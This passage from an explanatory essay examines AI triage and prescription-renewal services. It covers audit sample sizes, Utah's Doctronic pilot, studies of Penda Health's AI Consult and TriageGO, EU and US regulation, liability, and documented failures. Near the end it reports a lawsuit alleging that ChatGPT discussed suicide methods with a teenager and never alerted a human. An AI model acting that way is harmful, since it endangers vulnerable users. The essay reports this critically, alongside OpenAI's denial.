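To show that a router misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients it clears, an operator therefore has to audit about 3,000 cleared cases and find no missed referrals. If the audit finds one, the operator has to audit about 4,700 cases in total. The audits have to select cases at random and follow up the patients, as described earlier.

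A safety stop is different from a missed referral. AMIE could not miss a referral because its patients already had appointments. The supervisors watched for danger during the conversation and could not have detected a clot if the patient's answers did not suggest one.

Utah's sampling plan looks weak by this standard. The service completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or about 67 a month at most, so a 10% sample would cover about seven a month. At that rate, checking 300 renewals would take nearly four years and checking 3,000 would take about 37. Volume should grow if the service becomes fully automatic, but a percentage sample gives the least protection when a service is small and new, so a fixed number of reviews per month would work better.

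The first two stages are more useful because together they cover 1,250 patients. If there were no failures among them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.24%. But physicians have already flagged 13 renewals for safety, so Utah cannot claim zero failures unless further review clears all 13. The state could instead estimate how serious the flagged errors were and how often each kind happens, but it would need to follow up with the patients.

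A miss rate of 0.1% is probably stricter than necessary for acne cream, but it may be too lenient for chest pain. A service that clears 100,000 patients a month for chest pain would miss 100 people at that rate, and many of them could die.

### When a clinician handles every case

AI can also check clinicians' work instead of doing it for them. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for something the clinician should review before continuing, but the clinician makes every decision.

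*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had an AI decision support tool and others did not. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The evidence is encouraging but has limits. Raters judged care from the clinicians' notes, so the tool may have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. The researchers found no significant difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, took part in the study. Penda had to coach its clinicians to act on red warnings, so another clinic that installed the software without that coaching might see less benefit.

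The Penda design prevents missed referrals because a clinician sees every patient. If the man with the sore calf goes to such a clinic, someone can examine his leg, and the tool may flag the case if the notes mention a flight but no test for a clot. The drawback is that clinicians also have to see people with colds. Penda's approach improves the care clinicians give but doesn't increase the number of patients they can see, which is what Utah is trying to do.

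Some emergency departments use TriageGO, a machine-learning tool developed at Johns Hopkins, when patients arrive. It estimates how likely a patient is to need critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and recommends a triage level, which the nurse can accept or reject. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) compared three departments before and after they introduced TriageGO. Nurses became better at identifying patients who turned out to be seriously ill, and patients moved through the departments faster.

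Other changes over the same period could explain part of that improvement, and the comparison cannot separate the software's performance from the nurses'. But if the software and the nurse both underestimate how urgent a case is, the patient is at least still in a hospital waiting room.

The British government plans to use AI earlier, before the patient has contacted anyone. England's *10 Year Health Plan*, published in July 2025, includes My NHS GP, a tool in the NHS App that would use AI to advise people with non-urgent problems and direct them to the right service.

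An AI tool for non-urgent care has to be good at recognising emergencies, which is the hardest part of its task, because patients may not realise that their problem is urgent. The man with the sore calf, for example, would open an app instead of going to a hospital because he considers his question non-urgent. The NHS has one advantage over a private chatbot, which is that it holds records of later hospital admissions. It could link these records to the app's advice and find many of the app's missed referrals, including those of patients who never complained.

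### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and override or stop it. These duties do not require a clinician to review each case. They were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this category until as late as December 2027.

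The AI Act also treats AI outside emergency care as high-risk if it is used in a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. European medical device rules require this approval for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The rules would still apply to a triage tool that tells patients what care they need, even if its developer called it an adviser for everyday complaints.

Regulation is less clear in the United States. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, but only software for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still choose not to enforce its rules against products it considers low-risk.

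According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah. Utah could suspend only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law and responsible for any federal permits it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the same questions about whether the software is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission, and whether anything but a licensed human can prescribe.

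In practice, a state agency's agreement with a company sets most of the referral rules for these patients. That makes the missing definitions more important, because no federal standard specifies what sensitivity Doctronic must reach or how many cleared cases it must audit.

### Who is liable for a missed referral

Responsibility for a wrongly renewed prescription is less clear when the renewal is automated than when a physician makes it. It could fall on the developer, the physician whose name is on the prescription, the pharmacy or the state agency. Mello told Stanford Law School that US courts "have not worked that out", mostly because no one has yet brought them such a case.

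Under Utah's agreement, a patient who is harmed keeps every legal remedy against Doctronic. But state regulators will not discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to the physician, but it means nobody risks losing a licence over those renewals.

Doctronic's own terms, however, deny that the service creates a doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the critique that Nonalgorithmic cites. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, also reports Mello's concern that the terms disclaim liability for harm. Doctronic does have malpractice insurance for its AI, and the state's slides list changes to the terms that clarify liability. It is unknown whether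 a court would enforce the limits.

A missed referral is an especially difficult basis for a claim. The patient has to show that the software should have referred her and that a clinician would have changed the outcome. The second point is B in the threshold formula, applied to one person. She will need a record of what she told the software, but the agreement exempts Doctronic from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. The company must log each decision for review, so the evidence should exist, although she may struggle to get it.

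A new Product Liability Directive will strengthen the position of patients in the European Union. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, so a patient can claim for harm from a defect without proving that the developer was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. An undocumented referral threshold could seriously weaken a developer's defence in such a case.

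### Documented failures and allegations

Official findings about automated services that failed to refer a patient are rare. One of the clearest concerns software used by a call handler at NHS 111, England's telephone advice line. William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014, after his mother had taken him to GPs and called the line. The call handler, who was not a clinician, worked through questions on a screen. In a 2016 report, NHS England's investigators found that several people had missed chances to save him, that the software was poor at picking up the warning signs of sepsis, and that a doctor or nurse might have recognised from the call that he needed urgent care.

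The software's questions had the weakness of fixed rules discussed earlier. The call handler was not a safeguard either, because their job was to follow the software. Human oversight helps only if the person has the skill and authority to disagree with the software.

Babylon Health, a British company, had a symptom checker that gave advice without a clinician. The established facts about it come from tests. David Watkins, a cancer specialist, entered invented patients and published the results. The app suggested a panic attack or depression for a woman with typical heart attack symptoms, but raised the possibility of a heart attack for a man with the same symptoms. Babylon said his criticism was unfair. The recordings show that the software could fail in this way, but not that the failure harmed a patient.

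Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. In a lawsuit, his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him over several months and never brought in a human, although OpenAI's systems had detected the danger. In its response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because advice to seek help is not a referral if nobody else learns of the danger. ChatGPT also had no clinician to refer him to.

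In Utah, physicians flagged 13 renewals, but the public figures do not show whether any of those patients came to harm. Doctronic claims there were no adverse events, which is hard to assess because the company has to report only those it becomes aware of. A patient who faints on an outdated dose of a blood pressure drug may go to a hospital where the doctors have never heard of the pilot and would have no reason to tell Doctronic.
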